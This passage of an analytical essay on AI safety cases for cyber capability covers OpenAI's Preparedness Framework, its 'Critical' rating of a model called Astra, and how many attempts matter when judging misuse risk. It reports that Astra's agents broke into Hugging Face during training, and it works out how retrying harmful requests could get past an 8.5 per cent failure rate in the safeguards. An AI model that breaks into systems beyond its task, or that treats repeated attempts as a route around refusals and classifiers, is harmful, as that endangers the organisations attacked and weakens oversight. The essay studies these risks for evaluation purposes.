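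The comparison has limits even with good data. A model that costs as much as an expert could still increase the danger, because an attacker can start a thousand runs in an afternoon but can't hire a thousand experts. An attacker who can't use a fuzzer and has no contacts to hire an expert may also have no other option. The relevant comparison is therefore with what a particular attacker could otherwise do. That comparison still measures only the danger the model adds, and the software may already be easy to attack without it.

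### Where cyber inability claims stand

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first and need other arguments once their models crossed dangerous thresholds. OpenAI has now reached that point for cyberattacks. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and also during development for models with Critical capability.

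A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find previously unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them in many well-protected critical systems, without human help;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that it has, making GPT-6 Astra the first model OpenAI has placed at this level. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks on both. It also discovered two zero-days during a test meant to use known bugs.

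A few successes were enough to show that Astra could find real bugs, but no number of failures can completely prove that a weaker model can't. OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training in the summer, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

OpenAI now justifies releasing Astra mainly by arguing that it can control misuse, and the number of attempts matters for that argument too. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one through in eight requests. Real attackers would find it harder, because OpenAI also uses separate classifiers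 and watches for suspicious accounts.

Claims that a model lacks Critical-level capability now concern weaker models. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol and its earlier models no higher than High, which implies that they can't do what the Critical definition describes. But the definition doesn't specify a number of attempts or a cost. OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities and uses far fewer tokens. Part of Astra's advantage may therefore be lower cost, which an attacker using GPT-5.6 Sol could partly offset with a larger budget. To test that, OpenAI would have to measure how GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate changes as its budget rises, and publish the number of runs at each budget.
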